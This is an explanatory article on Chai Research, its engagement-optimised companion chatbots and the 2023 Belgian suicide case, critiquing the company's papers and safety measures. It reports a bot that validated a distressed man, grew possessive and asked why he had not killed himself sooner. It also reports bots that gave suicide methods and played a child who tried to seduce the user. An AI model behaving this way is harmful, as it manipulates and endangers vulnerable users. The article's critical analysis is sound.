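# William Beauchamp, Chai Research and the Belgian Chatbot Suicide Case

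## William Beauchamp and how the Chai app was built, up to March 2023

William Beauchamp is the British co-founder and chief executive of Chai Research, now based in Palo Alto, California. Its app, Chai, offers companion chatbots, which are AI characters that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional figure rather than carrying out tasks. Beauchamp became known outside the technology industry in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai bot called Eliza. That month, Beauchamp and thirteen co-authors released a paper on how the company made its chatbots more engaging.

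### From betting markets to language models

Beauchamp was born in London and graduated in economics from Cambridge in 2012. He told most of his story in a January 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said he won about $100,000 at poker as a student, and when friends took jobs at trading firms, he thought he would earn more by trading his own money. Two short profiles differ on the details. Welcome to the Jungle's *Seamless Capital* dates the winnings to before university and puts them at over £100,000, while according to Coruzant's *William Beauchamp*, he first applied to several respected firms without success.

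The trading business became Seamless Capital, which he started in 2013. Beauchamp taught himself Python and spent about three years building neural networks and other statistical models to predict prices. Many of those prices were betting odds. When he appeared on the podcast Chat With Traders in May 2021, the firm had 15 staff and an annual turnover of £50 million, and its main market was Hong Kong horse racing. The team traded only its own money, and Beauchamp said it made a profit of about £5 million a year.

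Around his thirtieth birthday, some four years before the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp decided that Seamless would make its staff rich but have little effect on anything else. He considered cryptocurrency but expected that even success there would get him into trouble, and he preferred to build "something that governments wouldn't have a problem with". Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, had not yet reached the general public. He had tried some open-source ones and read the research on scaling laws, which describe how such models improve predictably as they grow, and he thought the necessary technology already existed.

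### The case for an open platform

Beauchamp wanted the product to be a platform because he thought many people should be able to make AI. As he understood them, the field's leading figures spoke of a single intelligence that would belong to whoever had the most data, computing power and researchers. He compared this to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, for which one publisher gathers the experts. He preferred Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and YouTube, where creators need no studio's permission and an algorithm promotes whatever people choose to watch. He also cited finance, where many small firms, each with its own speciality and algorithms, trade in a shared marketplace.

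The Wikipedia comparison fits how content is written better than how it is corrected, because Wikipedia's editors can see and delete each other's work, while a conversation with a chatbot normally has only one human reader.

William Beauchamp began the work with his sister in Cambridge in 2020, according to a 2026 press release from CHAI AI, as the company now calls itself. In a business plan dated 20 February 2021, Chai (2021) described a platform, which it compared to YouTube, where some people would upload chatbots and others would talk to them, alone or in groups. The imagined users included a 16-year-old stuck on her maths homework and a bullied teenager looking for an LGBT support bot. In a sample exchange, a "therapeutic bot" called Athena tells a returning user that it was sad not to see him the day before. The plan discusses revenue but not safety, though Chai had existed for only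 three weeks and had hardly any users.

### The therapist bot

At first only programmers could make bots. A developer wrote a Python script that took a user's message as text and returned text, and Chai hosted and ran it. Product Hunt's *Chai* (2021), an August launch listing, advertised the app and a software package for building such bots.

Beauchamp's first bot fetched popular stories from Reddit and let the user chat about them. Hardly anyone wanted it. His second, which suggested recipes from whatever was in the fridge, also failed, but he kept making new ones night after night. The programmers he knew thought chatbots were embarrassing and declined to help. Then he suggested that his sister, who was finishing college and might want to learn Python, submit a bot. She built a therapist bot. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average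 of 20 minutes on it and were talking to her bot.

Beauchamp concluded that language models were far better than the alternatives at conversation for its own sake, whereas people could already get news from Twitter and good recipes from newspapers. A language model answered at once, even at three in the morning, and it gave compliments freely and didn't judge. He thought people wanted to talk to "human like entities" and to have fun. From then on, he looked less to Google as an example and more to Instagram.

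The story rests on his memory four years later and on a very small group of users. The idea of a therapy bot may also have surprised him less than he suggested, since the February 2021 plan included Athena, though it is unclear whether Athena was his sister's bot. More important for what followed, he was persuaded by how long people spent with the bot. Twenty minutes of use suggests that they found something in it, but doesn't show whether they felt better afterwards. Beauchamp believed that many did, and told Latent Space that users with eating disorders or depression credited the AI with helping them. In the 2021 plan, however, he wrote of his own tests, "When I'm in a chat alone, it feels sad." By 2025 he thought that people who talk to an AI feel they have a friend.

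### How users came to make the bots

His other guesses at what people wanted, including a Kanye West bot, did no better than the recipes. So Chai let users create the characters themselves, without programming. A user now chose a name and a picture and wrote a description. The description served as a prompt, which is text given to the language model before the conversation to steer its replies. The model was GPT-J, an open-source system with 6 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), released by the research group EleutherAI. Users made kinds of characters that Beauchamp said he would never have thought of, including playground bullies to argue with and a range of romantic types. *Chai AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also notes that making a bot takes no coding skills.

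Users write the characters, but Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that all the characters run on the company's own models. Chai therefore decides how the model is trained and which of its possible replies reaches the user. A change to either affects every character, including the bully, the boyfriend and the therapist.

By late 2022 or early 2023, the app had about 100,000 daily users, and Beauchamp had put roughly £2 million of his own money into it. Its rival Character.AI, whose founders had come from Google, had raised far more. Chai's users began to complain that its AI was stupid by comparison. Beauchamp roughly estimated that Chai spent a dollar per user per year on AI, and he thought Character.AI could afford a hundred times that. Chai therefore had good reason to want cheap ways of getting better replies from a small model.

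An undated company profile, AI Time Journal's *Chai Research Corp*, lists reasons applicants might dislike working at Chai. One is "we write code not papers". Another compares "AI safety" with Chai in emojis, which the page now displays as question marks.

### The engagement paper of March 2023

It did write one paper that month. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out a method in three stages, with Beauchamp as the last-named author. (The "millions" are doubtful. The authors counted 531,044 conversations on the app on 25 October 2022, which fits Beauchamp's later figure of 100,000 daily users much better.)

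The first stage was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen text. The team used a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland.

In the second stage they trained a reward model, a much smaller model that scores possible replies. OpenAI had built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by paying people to rank answers, in order to make the answers more helpful, honest and harmless. Irvine and colleagues considered such ranking slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could judge what is engaging, so they took their labels from users' behaviour. Under the "continues" label, a reply counted as good if the user went on talking after it, and the last one or few replies of every conversation counted as bad. Under the "retry" label, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the button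 that asks for a different one. The data came from 50 million partial conversations. The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose smallest size has 124 million parameters. It estimated the probability that a candidate reply was good by these labels, given the recent conversation.

The third stage, best-of-N selection, took place while the user waited. GPT-J wrote N different replies to the same message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent only the highest scorer. The team settled on N = 4. Generating sixteen replies lengthened conversations by about another 13.6%, but each doubling of N doubled the computation required, and every extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. Beauchamp later explained the principle to Latent Space: if the reward model predicts that the user will not respond to a reply, "don't bother sending it".

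The following example, with invented replies and scores, illustrates the effect. Suppose a user writes late in the evening that the kitchen is finally painted and it is nearly bedtime.

| Candidate reply | Invented score |
|---|---|
| "Well done. Sleep well, you've earned it!" | 0.29 |
| "Lovely! Which colour did you go for in the end?" | 0.81 |
| "Paint usually dries within a few hours." | 0.35 |
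| "I'm impressed. I would have given up after one wall." | 0.62 |

The app sends the question about the colour. The first reply is friendly and arguably suits the moment best, but good-night wishes in the training data tend to come at the end of conversations, where the "continues" rule marks replies as bad. The rule treats a user who went to sleep the same as one who left out of boredom. This lowers the scores of goodbyes even if nobody at Chai decided that the bots should discourage them.

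### What the experiments measured

The team's quickest measure of success was mean conversation length, the average number of user messages in a session. For a set of sessions $\mathcal{D}$, in which a session $C$ contains $|C|$ pairs of a user message and a reply, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MCL}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

For example, sessions of 4, 10 and 40 user messages give a mean of 18. A few very long conversations made this average unstable. On the October day examined in the paper, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The paper therefore excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages, which also removed from this measure the people who were talking to a bot the most.

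In its own account of the method, Chai Research called retention on day 30 its "north star metric" and treated conversation length as a stand-in that was easier to measure. Retention is the share of new users who come back on a given later day. Length also had a more direct commercial side, because users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day. A visible cluster of conversations stopped exactly at that limit.

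All the tests were A/B tests on the live app, in which the company assigned users at random to different versions and compared what they did. Most lasted about twelve hours. For the retention tests, the team put new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. The most informative of these compared a chatbot without a reward model to the same chatbot with each of three reward models, each trained on a different target.

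| Target of the reward model | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the underlying retention rate. If 100 of 1,000 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, the combined target would raise that to about 130.

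The target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined target's lead over "does not retry" may be due to chance, but its lead over "continues" is much less likely to be. Most of the gain in retention seems to have come from avoiding replies that users disliked. This is the best defence of the method, because users who retry a reply are judging it themselves, and respecting their judgment is ordinary good service. The results need some caution because the released text still contains an editing note and an "X" in place of some numbers, but the main comparison is complete.

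The paper measures a chatbot's quality by conversation length, retry rate, star ratings and retention, none of which measures harm to the user. Someone who writes for hours in distress counts the same as someone enjoying a good story, and a person who comes back every day because they have nobody else to talk to counts as a success. The paper assumes that people talk longer and return more often when they find the replies captivating, which is reasonable for entertainment but a weaker assumption for an app whose first popular bot was a therapist.

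*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, like Chai, trained social chat models for engagement, in its case for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Meta gave this signal a smaller role than Chai did, using it to help select training examples. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, and separate safety classifiers blocked unsafe messages and replies. Irvine and colleagues describe no such check in the Chai system they tested, though the app may have had other safeguards.

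## The Belgian death and Beauchamp's statements to the press, spring 2023

La Libre, a French-language daily, reported the Belgian man's death on 28 March 2023, a few weeks after he died. He was in his thirties and had talked to the chatbot Eliza for six weeks. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023) calls him Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children.

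Pierre was a health researcher. His employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but he set it aside after a disappointing publication and began reading about climate change. Claire said he became obsessed with the subject over about two years. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. When he began talking to Eliza, he told Claire it was a chatbot from an American start-up. She paid little attention at first, though he was soon typing to it morning and evening. She learned what he had been writing only after his death, from conversations saved on his computer and phone.

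La Libre based its report on a two-hour interview with Claire and on the conversations themselves, which its journalist read. The newspaper came into contact with the family through Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert. Claire's father had written to De Ketelaere after hearing her call on television for more accountability from technology companies. De Ketelaere also attended the interview.

### What the conversations show

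The newspaper printed only a small part of the six weeks of exchanges. By its account, they began as a rational discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what technology could do about them. Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. Later the bot's messages became possessive. It claimed that he loved it more than he loved his wife, and when he worried about what would happen to her and the children, it replied that they were dead.

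In the last exchange, which La Libre printed in full, the bot asked Pierre why he had not acted sooner on his wish to die, and whether he still wanted to join it. It did not suggest in that exchange that he seek help. De Ketelaere told Lovens (2023) in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* that Eliza should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up, but that the conversation continued "as if nothing had happened".

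The best-known part of the story, Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet, comes from Claire's summary of what she read. La Libre did not print the bot's reply. Other outlets soon reported this part with more certainty. According to Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023), Eliza encouraged him to end his life after he proposed the sacrifice. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* presents a line about living together in paradise as the bot's answer to his suicidal thoughts. In La Libre, the line appears in a passage about love and jealousy, which doesn't show what Pierre had just written. The last exchange, which La Libre did print, is better evidence against the bot than either retelling.

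It is also unclear which Eliza Pierre was talking to. A Vice reporter found that Chai's default bot was named Eliza, but that searching for the name also brought up several user-created bots with different personalities. Chai's model produced the replies in either case, but Chai was presumably responsible for the character's description only if Pierre used the default bot. Otherwise, another user had written it.

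De Ketelaere suspected that a person was having fun at Pierre's expense. She pointed to exclamation marks, outbursts such as "Oh, God no…" and Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations. But she had also found a rule in the bot makers' online discussions that barred them from typing replies live, though they could load samples of human dialogue into a bot. A simpler explanation is that Chai had trained its model on novels and other fiction, where characters exclaim, complain about work and remember past events, so the model would produce such sentences without anyone typing them.

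### Whether the conversations caused the death

Claire was convinced that her husband would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. According to La Libre, a psychiatrist he had occasionally consulted shared her view. The timing fits this view, since he had lived with his fear about the climate for two years and died after six weeks of talking to the bot.

There were earlier signs of danger, however. About a year before his death, before he discovered Eliza, Pierre went through a difficult period and Claire urged him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment. The last exchange also alludes to an earlier attempt, apparently after he had discovered Eliza, which the article does not explain. Euronews reported Claire's view that his state before he used the chatbot was worrying, but not so extreme that he would have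 killed himself.

Verheyden (2023), who covers technology and society for the Belgian public broadcaster VRT, explained in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* why VRT did not interview the widow. VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks. VRT asked the family's intermediary whether the man had had psychological problems before he began using Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic and whether he took medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and said the aim was to discuss how to prevent such deaths. VRT withdrew, and by then it was no longer welcome.

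Verheyden concluded that a direct link was hard to prove and that the public was hearing too simple a story. He was right that without the medical history, nobody outside the family could weigh the chatbot's influence against other possible causes. But he also thought the excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot did not stop the man. That is too mild, because the excerpt includes a message from the chatbot asking why he had not killed himself sooner, which does more than fail to stop him.

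Press coverage of the case mentions no inquest or court ruling on the cause of death, so the claim that the chatbot caused Pierre's death remains the opinion of his widow and his psychiatrist. Later work makes it less surprising that a chatbot would agree with a man in Pierre's state. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) warns that chatbots designed for engagement often validate what users think, which is risky for people with severe psychiatric conditions. The warning is about chatbots in general and is not based on a test of Chai.

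### What Chai's founders told the press

Chai had to answer questions about suicide before La Libre published anything. De Standaard, a Dutch-language daily, had been trying out the app, and at the end of the previous week it sent Thomas Rialan, Beauchamp's co-founder, a screenshot of a bot urging suicide. Rialan replied that the bots were meant to be friends and that "the intent was never to harm people". He said Chai was a very small team working hard to make the app safe. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that a few days later he sent a screenshot meant to prove that since Monday, evidently 27 March, Chai's bots had shown a warning when a user mentioned suicide.

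La Libre reported the same change the next day. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* quotes the chatbot's founder, without naming him, as telling La Libre that his team was "working to improve the safety of the AI".

Beauchamp gave his fullest answers to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, which published them on 30 March in *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). He said that from the moment the company heard of the death, it "worked around the clock to get this feature implemented". With the feature, he said, Chai would now show a helpful text underneath whenever anyone discussed something that might not be safe, "in the exact same way that Twitter or Instagram does".

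Beauchamp also said Chai had 5 million users. That figure probably counts everyone who had ever signed up, since only about 100,000 people used the app each day. With millions of users, he said, "you see the entire spectrum of human behavior". He said the company was trying to minimise harm and to maximise what people got from the Chai model, "this model that they can love". Some users asked to marry the AI, he said, and it was a tragedy to hear of people experiencing something bad.

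Rialan was more direct about responsibility. Some of the blame was falling on EleutherAI, which had released GPT-J, but he told Vice that this would not be accurate because the "optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. The two founders also said they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its replies. In Chai's March paper, the feedback was instead users' behaviour.

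In April, Beauchamp and Rialan said in a joint statement to the American news site Insider that the warning was reaching all users that day. This is hard to reconcile with Rialan's screenshot for De Standaard unless Chai switched the warning on for some users first and for the rest about a week later. That would fit Chai's practice of testing nearly everything on part of its audience, but a reader of the March reports would have thought that everyone already had the warning.

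The founders didn't dispute that the man had used their app, they called the death a tragedy, and Rialan said the emotional tuning was the company's own work. A handful of people built the warning within days, so technical difficulty can hardly explain why the app didn't already have one. De Standaard pointed out that most social networks already had something similar, and Beauchamp's own comparison implies that he knew this.

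Neither founder told these outlets whether Chai had read Pierre's conversations or received earlier complaints about suicide. They did not explain which words would trigger the text, or in which languages, and they announced no change to the training that rewarded long conversations. Beauchamp's remark about the spectrum of human behaviour attributes the risk to the variety of users. That is only part of the explanation, because in the printed excerpt the bot asked Pierre why he had waited.

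### The crisis message

Beauchamp sent Vice a picture of the new feature. It shows a user asking a bot called Emiko what it thinks of suicide. The bot replies, "It's pretty bad if you ask me", and the user is given a suicide hotline. According to The Markup, the wording Chai described to La Libre was "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

As Beauchamp described it, the app detects a risky subject and displays the message below the character's reply, which stays in place. He said nothing about blocking or rewriting a harmful reply, or about ending the conversation, which was what De Ketelaere wanted.

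For this reason, the comparison with Twitter and Instagram is only partly valid. When a social network shows a helpline next to a post about suicide, the post was written by another person. On Chai, the company supplies the helpline and its model also generates the reply. If the reply is harmful, the company is sending the user two contradictory messages, one from a character the user may have talked to every day for weeks.

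### The reporters' trials

De Standaard tested the app before the feature existed. Its reporter created a bot called Shirley, posed as a depressed person and talked about negative feelings. The bot tried a few times to cheer the reporter up, but moments later it suggested a life of crime, then killing someone, and finally suicide. When the reporter asked whether it really meant this, it replied that someone who wanted to die should go ahead. No warning appeared, either then or in an earlier conversation about suicide. Chai did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could switch off. The app also repeatedly urged the reporter to take out a subscription at €14 a month.

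Vice tried the app in the last days of March, after Beauchamp had announced the feature. Its reporter asked a bot for help in dying by suicide, and the bot supplied detailed and dangerous information. According to Euronews, the bot first tried to dissuade the reporter and then answered with enthusiasm. Vice's article says in one place that the bot needed "very little prompting" and in another that the request was explicit. It does not mention whether the helpline text appeared under the replies. The feature may have worked as Beauchamp promised, which would still have left the dangerous answer on the screen above the helpline text. Or the feature may not yet have reached Vice's reporter.

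These trials show that Chai's bots could encourage suicide in March 2023 and could give dangerous information even after the announcement. They don't show how often this happened, because neither newsroom reported how many attempts it made, and reporters have more reason to write about a failure than about an uneventful chat. But the failures were probably not very rare. If only one such conversation in a hundred had gone wrong, a reporter who tried five times would have had about a 5% chance of seeing a failure.

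The two trials also cannot show how the app differed before and after the change, because the reporters used different bots and asked different things, and Chai's model could answer the same question well once and badly the next time. This variation limits the company's evidence too, since a screenshot of one good answer proves only that the message could appear. A fair test would send the same messages to many bots, many times, with and without the feature. It would also need long conversations, because Pierre talked to Eliza for six weeks, while the reporters played a part for a short time. Only Chai had the records to show what happened to real users. Australia's eSafety regulator later used its legal powers to question the company, but did not publish findings until 2026.

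### The first critics

Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium who later filed a formal complaint against Chai, told the newspaper Le Soir that the case showed "an extremely strong emotional dependence" that had led a father to suicide. He said the conversations also showed how few guarantees there were against the chatbot's dangers. Vice quoted both remarks.

Chai's new message addressed the second of these, at least in part. It did little about dependence, which grows over weeks of talk about the climate, work or love, when no helpline appears because nobody has mentioned suicide. Beauchamp and Dewitte were describing much the same thing, since a man who has withdrawn from his family may be unable to leave a model that, in Beauchamp's description, people can love. Neither founder replied to Dewitte directly in this coverage, and nothing they announced that spring would have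 made the bots less affectionate.

People can form such an attachment even to a simple program. Vice cited the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a computer with understanding and feelings. The effect is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, which could do little more than turn users' own words back on them. The Chai bot shared only its name with that program, and Chai's model could also produce messages declaring love and expressing jealousy. Vice contrasted this with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose makers trained them not to present themselves as emotional beings.

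The Vice article quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said that language models have no empathy and no understanding of what they produce, and that using them in sensitive situations means taking "unknown risks". Her remarks have since been widely repeated as a comment on Pierre's death, but Vice had asked her about Koko, a mental health nonprofit that had tried out an AI chatbot on people seeking counselling. Her argument may well apply to Chai, although Chai did not market its app as a mental health service.

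De Ketelaere compared chatbots to medicines, which companies must test for side effects before selling, and told Lovens that chatbot makers did the opposite because they were racing each other. She wanted the European Union to move chatbots from the "acceptable risk" category of its planned AI law to the "high risk" or "unacceptable" one.

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, responded on the day La Libre published the story, having spoken with the family the week before. He called the death a grave precedent and said it was important to establish who was responsible. Belga News Agency quoted him as saying that technology "can in no way allow content publishers to avoid their own responsibilities". He also dwelt on the dangers of ChatGPT, which Pierre had not been using. This confusion was common that week. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following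 exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) names ChatGPT in its title, although its text correctly identifies the model as GPT-J.

Michel did not say who the publisher is when a user writes a character and a company's model writes its lines. Rialan came close to answering this two days later, when he told Vice that Chai had made the model emotional and engaging. In the longer term, Michel wanted people to better understand how algorithms affect their lives, and he set up a working group to examine the EU's draft AI Act and propose changes.

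## Chai's safety papers and its removal from the app stores, April to October 2023

In the three months after La Libre's report, Beauchamp co-authored two papers on chatbot safety, one in April and one in June. Neither mentions the Belgian death or the crisis message. In October, The Times of London reported on user-created bots that encouraged suicide, murder and underage sex, and Apple and Google removed Chai from their app stores.

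### Five models and a safety score

In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and five colleagues, including Beauchamp and Rialan, examined whether moderation makes a chatbot less enjoyable. They addressed some users' complaint that companies moderate chatbots too much, for instance by stopping a bot from impersonating a famous character, and recommended a "light-touch approach to moderation". Their experiment measured whether users came back to the app, not whether moderation protected anyone from harm.

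The team compared five models. The first was the model from Chai's engagement paper, GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, and the second had further training on safer literature. The app lets users rewrite a bot's reply, and the team trained the next two models on these edits, which show what users would rather have read. One was trained only on edits that had passed a safety filter, and the other on all of them. The fifth was the model trained on all edits, with an added filter that rejected unsafe replies.

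To choose safe training text, Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic text classifier. They list six categories that it flags: hate, threatening hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence. The list omits self-harm, which Chai's June paper names as one of OpenAI's categories. Lu and colleagues may have just left it off the list, but if the list is complete, the filter would have kept user edits that presented suicide as romantic, provided they were neither sexual nor violent.

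The safety score is one minus the average toxicity rating of a model's replies:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde{G}(\hat{y}_n)$$

Here $\hat{y}_n$ is one reply, $\tilde{G}$ is its toxicity rating between 0 and 1, and $N$ is 10,000 replies for each model. The ratings came from toxic-bert, a publicly available classifier. The team had used OpenAI's tool to select the training text, so they avoided using it to rate the replies as well. The score is an average, so 50% does not mean that half the replies were safe. Two replies rated 0.9 and 0.1 give the same score as two rated 0.5.

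Chai then gave each model to a separate group of new users and counted how many returned after 30 days. The retention figures are relative to the base model.

| Model | How it differs | Safety score | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-J fine-tuned on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Safer base | Base plus safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safe | Safer base plus filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
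| Unsafe | Safer base plus all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Unsafe with a filter | Unsafe model, unsafe replies rejected | 62.2% | +34.5% |

### Whether safety raised retention

Lu and colleagues conclude that users often prefer a safer system, up to a point, and that safety can therefore serve "business goals" as well as moral duties. The first three rows of the table seem to support this, since retention rises with the safety score, but the other two do not. The unsafe model had the lowest safety score of the five and still kept more new users than the safest one. The safer base and the filtered unsafe model scored almost the same for safety, but retention rose by 13.7% with the first and 34.5% with the second.

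Training on users' edits explains the results better. The three models trained this way had the highest retention, and their safety scores ranged from the lowest in the experiment to the highest. The authors concede that this training may have mattered more than safe design, but they do not say so in the abstract.

The edits also made the model less safe by the paper's own measure. The unsafe model scored 14.3 points lower than the safer base it was built on. Lu and colleagues reported a fall of almost 5 points, which is the difference between the unsafe model and the original base.

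Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of safety, with opposite results. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would have come back to the base model, about 121 would have come back to the safe model and 128 to the unsafe one, which differed from the safe model only in learning from unfiltered edits. So filtering the training text seems to have lost Chai some users, although it also left the safe model with fewer examples to learn from. Adding the reply filter to the unsafe model raised the number from 128 to about 135. This is the paper's best evidence that moderation can help, because only the filter changed.

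Both differences are small, and the paper gives neither the size of the groups nor a margin of error. If each figure were uncertain by about 4.5 points, as in the March retention tests, a seven-point gap would be only slightly larger than chance could produce. The paper places the best safety score for retention between 62.2% and 70.2%, a more precise range than results from only five models can support. As in the engagement paper, an "X" appears in place of a number, here the average length of a reply.

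Chai could apparently filter its bots' replies without driving users away, though in April 2023 a company that depended on engagement might have feared the opposite. This finding weakens any commercial excuse for leaving harmful replies on the screen, as the crisis message did.

### What a toxicity rating misses

The safety score formula includes the bot's reply but not the message it answers, so "I think you should do it" gets the same rating whether the user has asked about a new haircut or about suicide. Toxicity classifiers mainly detect insults, threats and obscenity, but a reply can be dangerous without any of these. For example, if a user writes that the world would be better off without him, the bot could affectionately agree by answering, "You see things so clearly, my love. Nobody else understands you as I do."

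La Libre described Eliza as a bot that went along with Pierre's reasoning and grew possessive. A pirate character who swore in an adventure story would lower Chai's score, even if the user had asked for the swearing and was enjoying it. Chai could have raised its score considerably by making characters more polite, but this would have done little to help a user in Pierre's position.

### How Chai screened user-created bots

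The June paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), deals more directly with the bots that users made. Beauchamp wrote it with three of his co-authors on the April paper. They acknowledge that users might create harmful bots, on purpose or by accident, and describe how Chai checked a new bot before other people could talk to it.

The system fed thousands of logged conversations to the new bot, which wrote replies as if it had been taking part. An automatic classifier rated the replies, and Chai discarded the bot if the ratings suggested that it was not safe enough. A second classifier blocked unsafe pictures. The underlying language model had also received safety training of the kind described in April, though the authors do not specify which of the five models users were using.

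This was a serious method because it tested what a bot wrote, and a harmless description can produce a nasty character. It also replayed thousands of conversations, far more than De Standaard or Vice could have tried. The paper omits details needed to judge how well the method worked: which classifier Chai used, how many bad replies a bot could give before it failed, and how many bots did fail. The Australian regulator eSafety later sought such details in legal notices it sent to Chai and three other companies in October 2025, which led to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

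The pass mark matters because a bot can behave well in nearly every conversation and still give dangerous answers to suicidal users. As a hypothetical example, suppose Chai replayed 2,000 conversations, ten of them with suicidal users, and the bot gave a dangerous answer in all ten. Only 0.5% of its replies would be unsafe, so it would pass if Chai rejected only bots with more than 1% unsafe replies. A separate test using only conversations with suicidal users would catch the problem, but the paper doesn't mention one.

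Replaying old conversations also shows only how the new bot continues a conversation that another character conducted, not where the new bot itself would lead a user over six weeks.

To monitor bots once they were public, Chai logged every conversation on a private server, reviewed some of them periodically, and could trace the full exchange when a user flagged a reply. Its engagement paper had already drawn on stored conversations, so Chai probably had a record of Pierre's conversations with Eliza. The June paper gives no deadline for dealing with a flagged reply and does not commit the company to removing the bot.

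The paper also presents frequent retraining as a safety measure. Chai retrained its model on recent conversations and updated the reward model with users' ratings and suggested replies, so that the system could handle new subjects. The June paper describes no filter for this retraining, although training on users' unfiltered suggestions had produced the least safe model in the April experiment.

### Counting unsafe words

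To show that the framework worked, Lu and colleagues offer a single number, the share of all words in a day's conversations that appear on a list of unsafe words:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(w_n \in V)$$

$N$ is the number of words that day, $w_n$ is one of them, and $V$ is the list. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. If 30 words in 1,000 are on the list, the result is 0.03, or 3%. The authors call this a safety score, though a lower figure is better. They based the list on OpenAI's categories, this time including self-harm.

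The figure fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. Two of those updates came before the Belgian death, and the paper does not separate the effect of the March model changes from that of other measures taken that month. It also compares different dates, whereas Chai's retention tests had assigned users at random, so some of the fall could reflect a change in who was using the app or what they wanted to talk about.

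More seriously, the count does not reflect who wrote a word or why. It rises when a user confides suicidal thoughts and when a bot urges her to ring a suicide helpline, but not when a bot tells a lonely man he loves it more than his wife, because none of those words would be on the list. The list contains only English words, so conversations in French or Dutch would hardly affect the count either.

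Rare disasters also barely affect a daily average. Chai handled about 2 million conversations a day, so one in which a bot encourages a suicide is one two-millionth of the total. Even a hundred such conversations a day would not visibly change the graph.

The authors concluded from this line that their model was "safe to be deployed". The count supports a narrower claim, that sexual, violent and hateful language had become less common on the app.

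### The Times investigation

Four months after the framework paper, The Times published an investigation of the app. Our Safer Schools (2023), a British service that advises schools on online safety, summarised it on 10 October. One user-created bot, named after a celebrity chef, gave details of suicide methods. Another presented itself as a 12-year-old girl whom the user was babysitting, and tried to seduce him. Members of the public said harmful content had stayed online after they reported it.

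Chai replied that it had taken steps to improve its AI and make it safer. When The Times tested the app again, the bots resisted toxic conversations better, but some still produced harmful content. The second test suggests that Chai's changes had some effect, but like the newspaper trials in the spring, it cannot show how much.

Chai hosted thousands of characters and had about a million monthly users, so two bad bots are weak evidence of how common such bots were, but better evidence of how well Chai screened them. The character of the 12-year-old should have been among the easiest to stop. Sexual content involving minors was one of the six categories in the April paper, so Chai already had a tool meant to recognise it. The bot's displayed name described the user as her babysitter, which was at least a reason to look more closely. Yet the June paper describes checks only on a bot's replies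 and picture, not on its name or written description.

These bots may have got through for innocent reasons. They may have been older than the screening, which the paper describes only for new bots, or the replayed conversations may never have touched on the subjects that brought out the worst replies. Neither would explain why reported content stayed up. Once a user had reported a bot, Chai no longer needed a classifier to find it, and the company had the whole conversation on its server. It needed someone to read the complaint and delete the character. Chai was a very small company, as Rialan had told De Standaard in March, and it may not have had enough people to do this. But it had chosen to let anyone publish a character, and the number of complaints was bound to grow with the number of characters.

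In a July 2026 press release about a new safety system at Chai, Beauchamp still described user-made content as a major challenge (PRUnderground, 2026). He said the company could not let any single user spoil the experience for others.

### Removal and return

Apple and Google took the app down after the investigation, according to Our Safer Schools. PiunikaWeb had reported on 9 October, in *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023), that users could no longer find it in either store, but did not know why. Chai told one user by email that the removal was temporary and that it expected the app to be back within a week or two.

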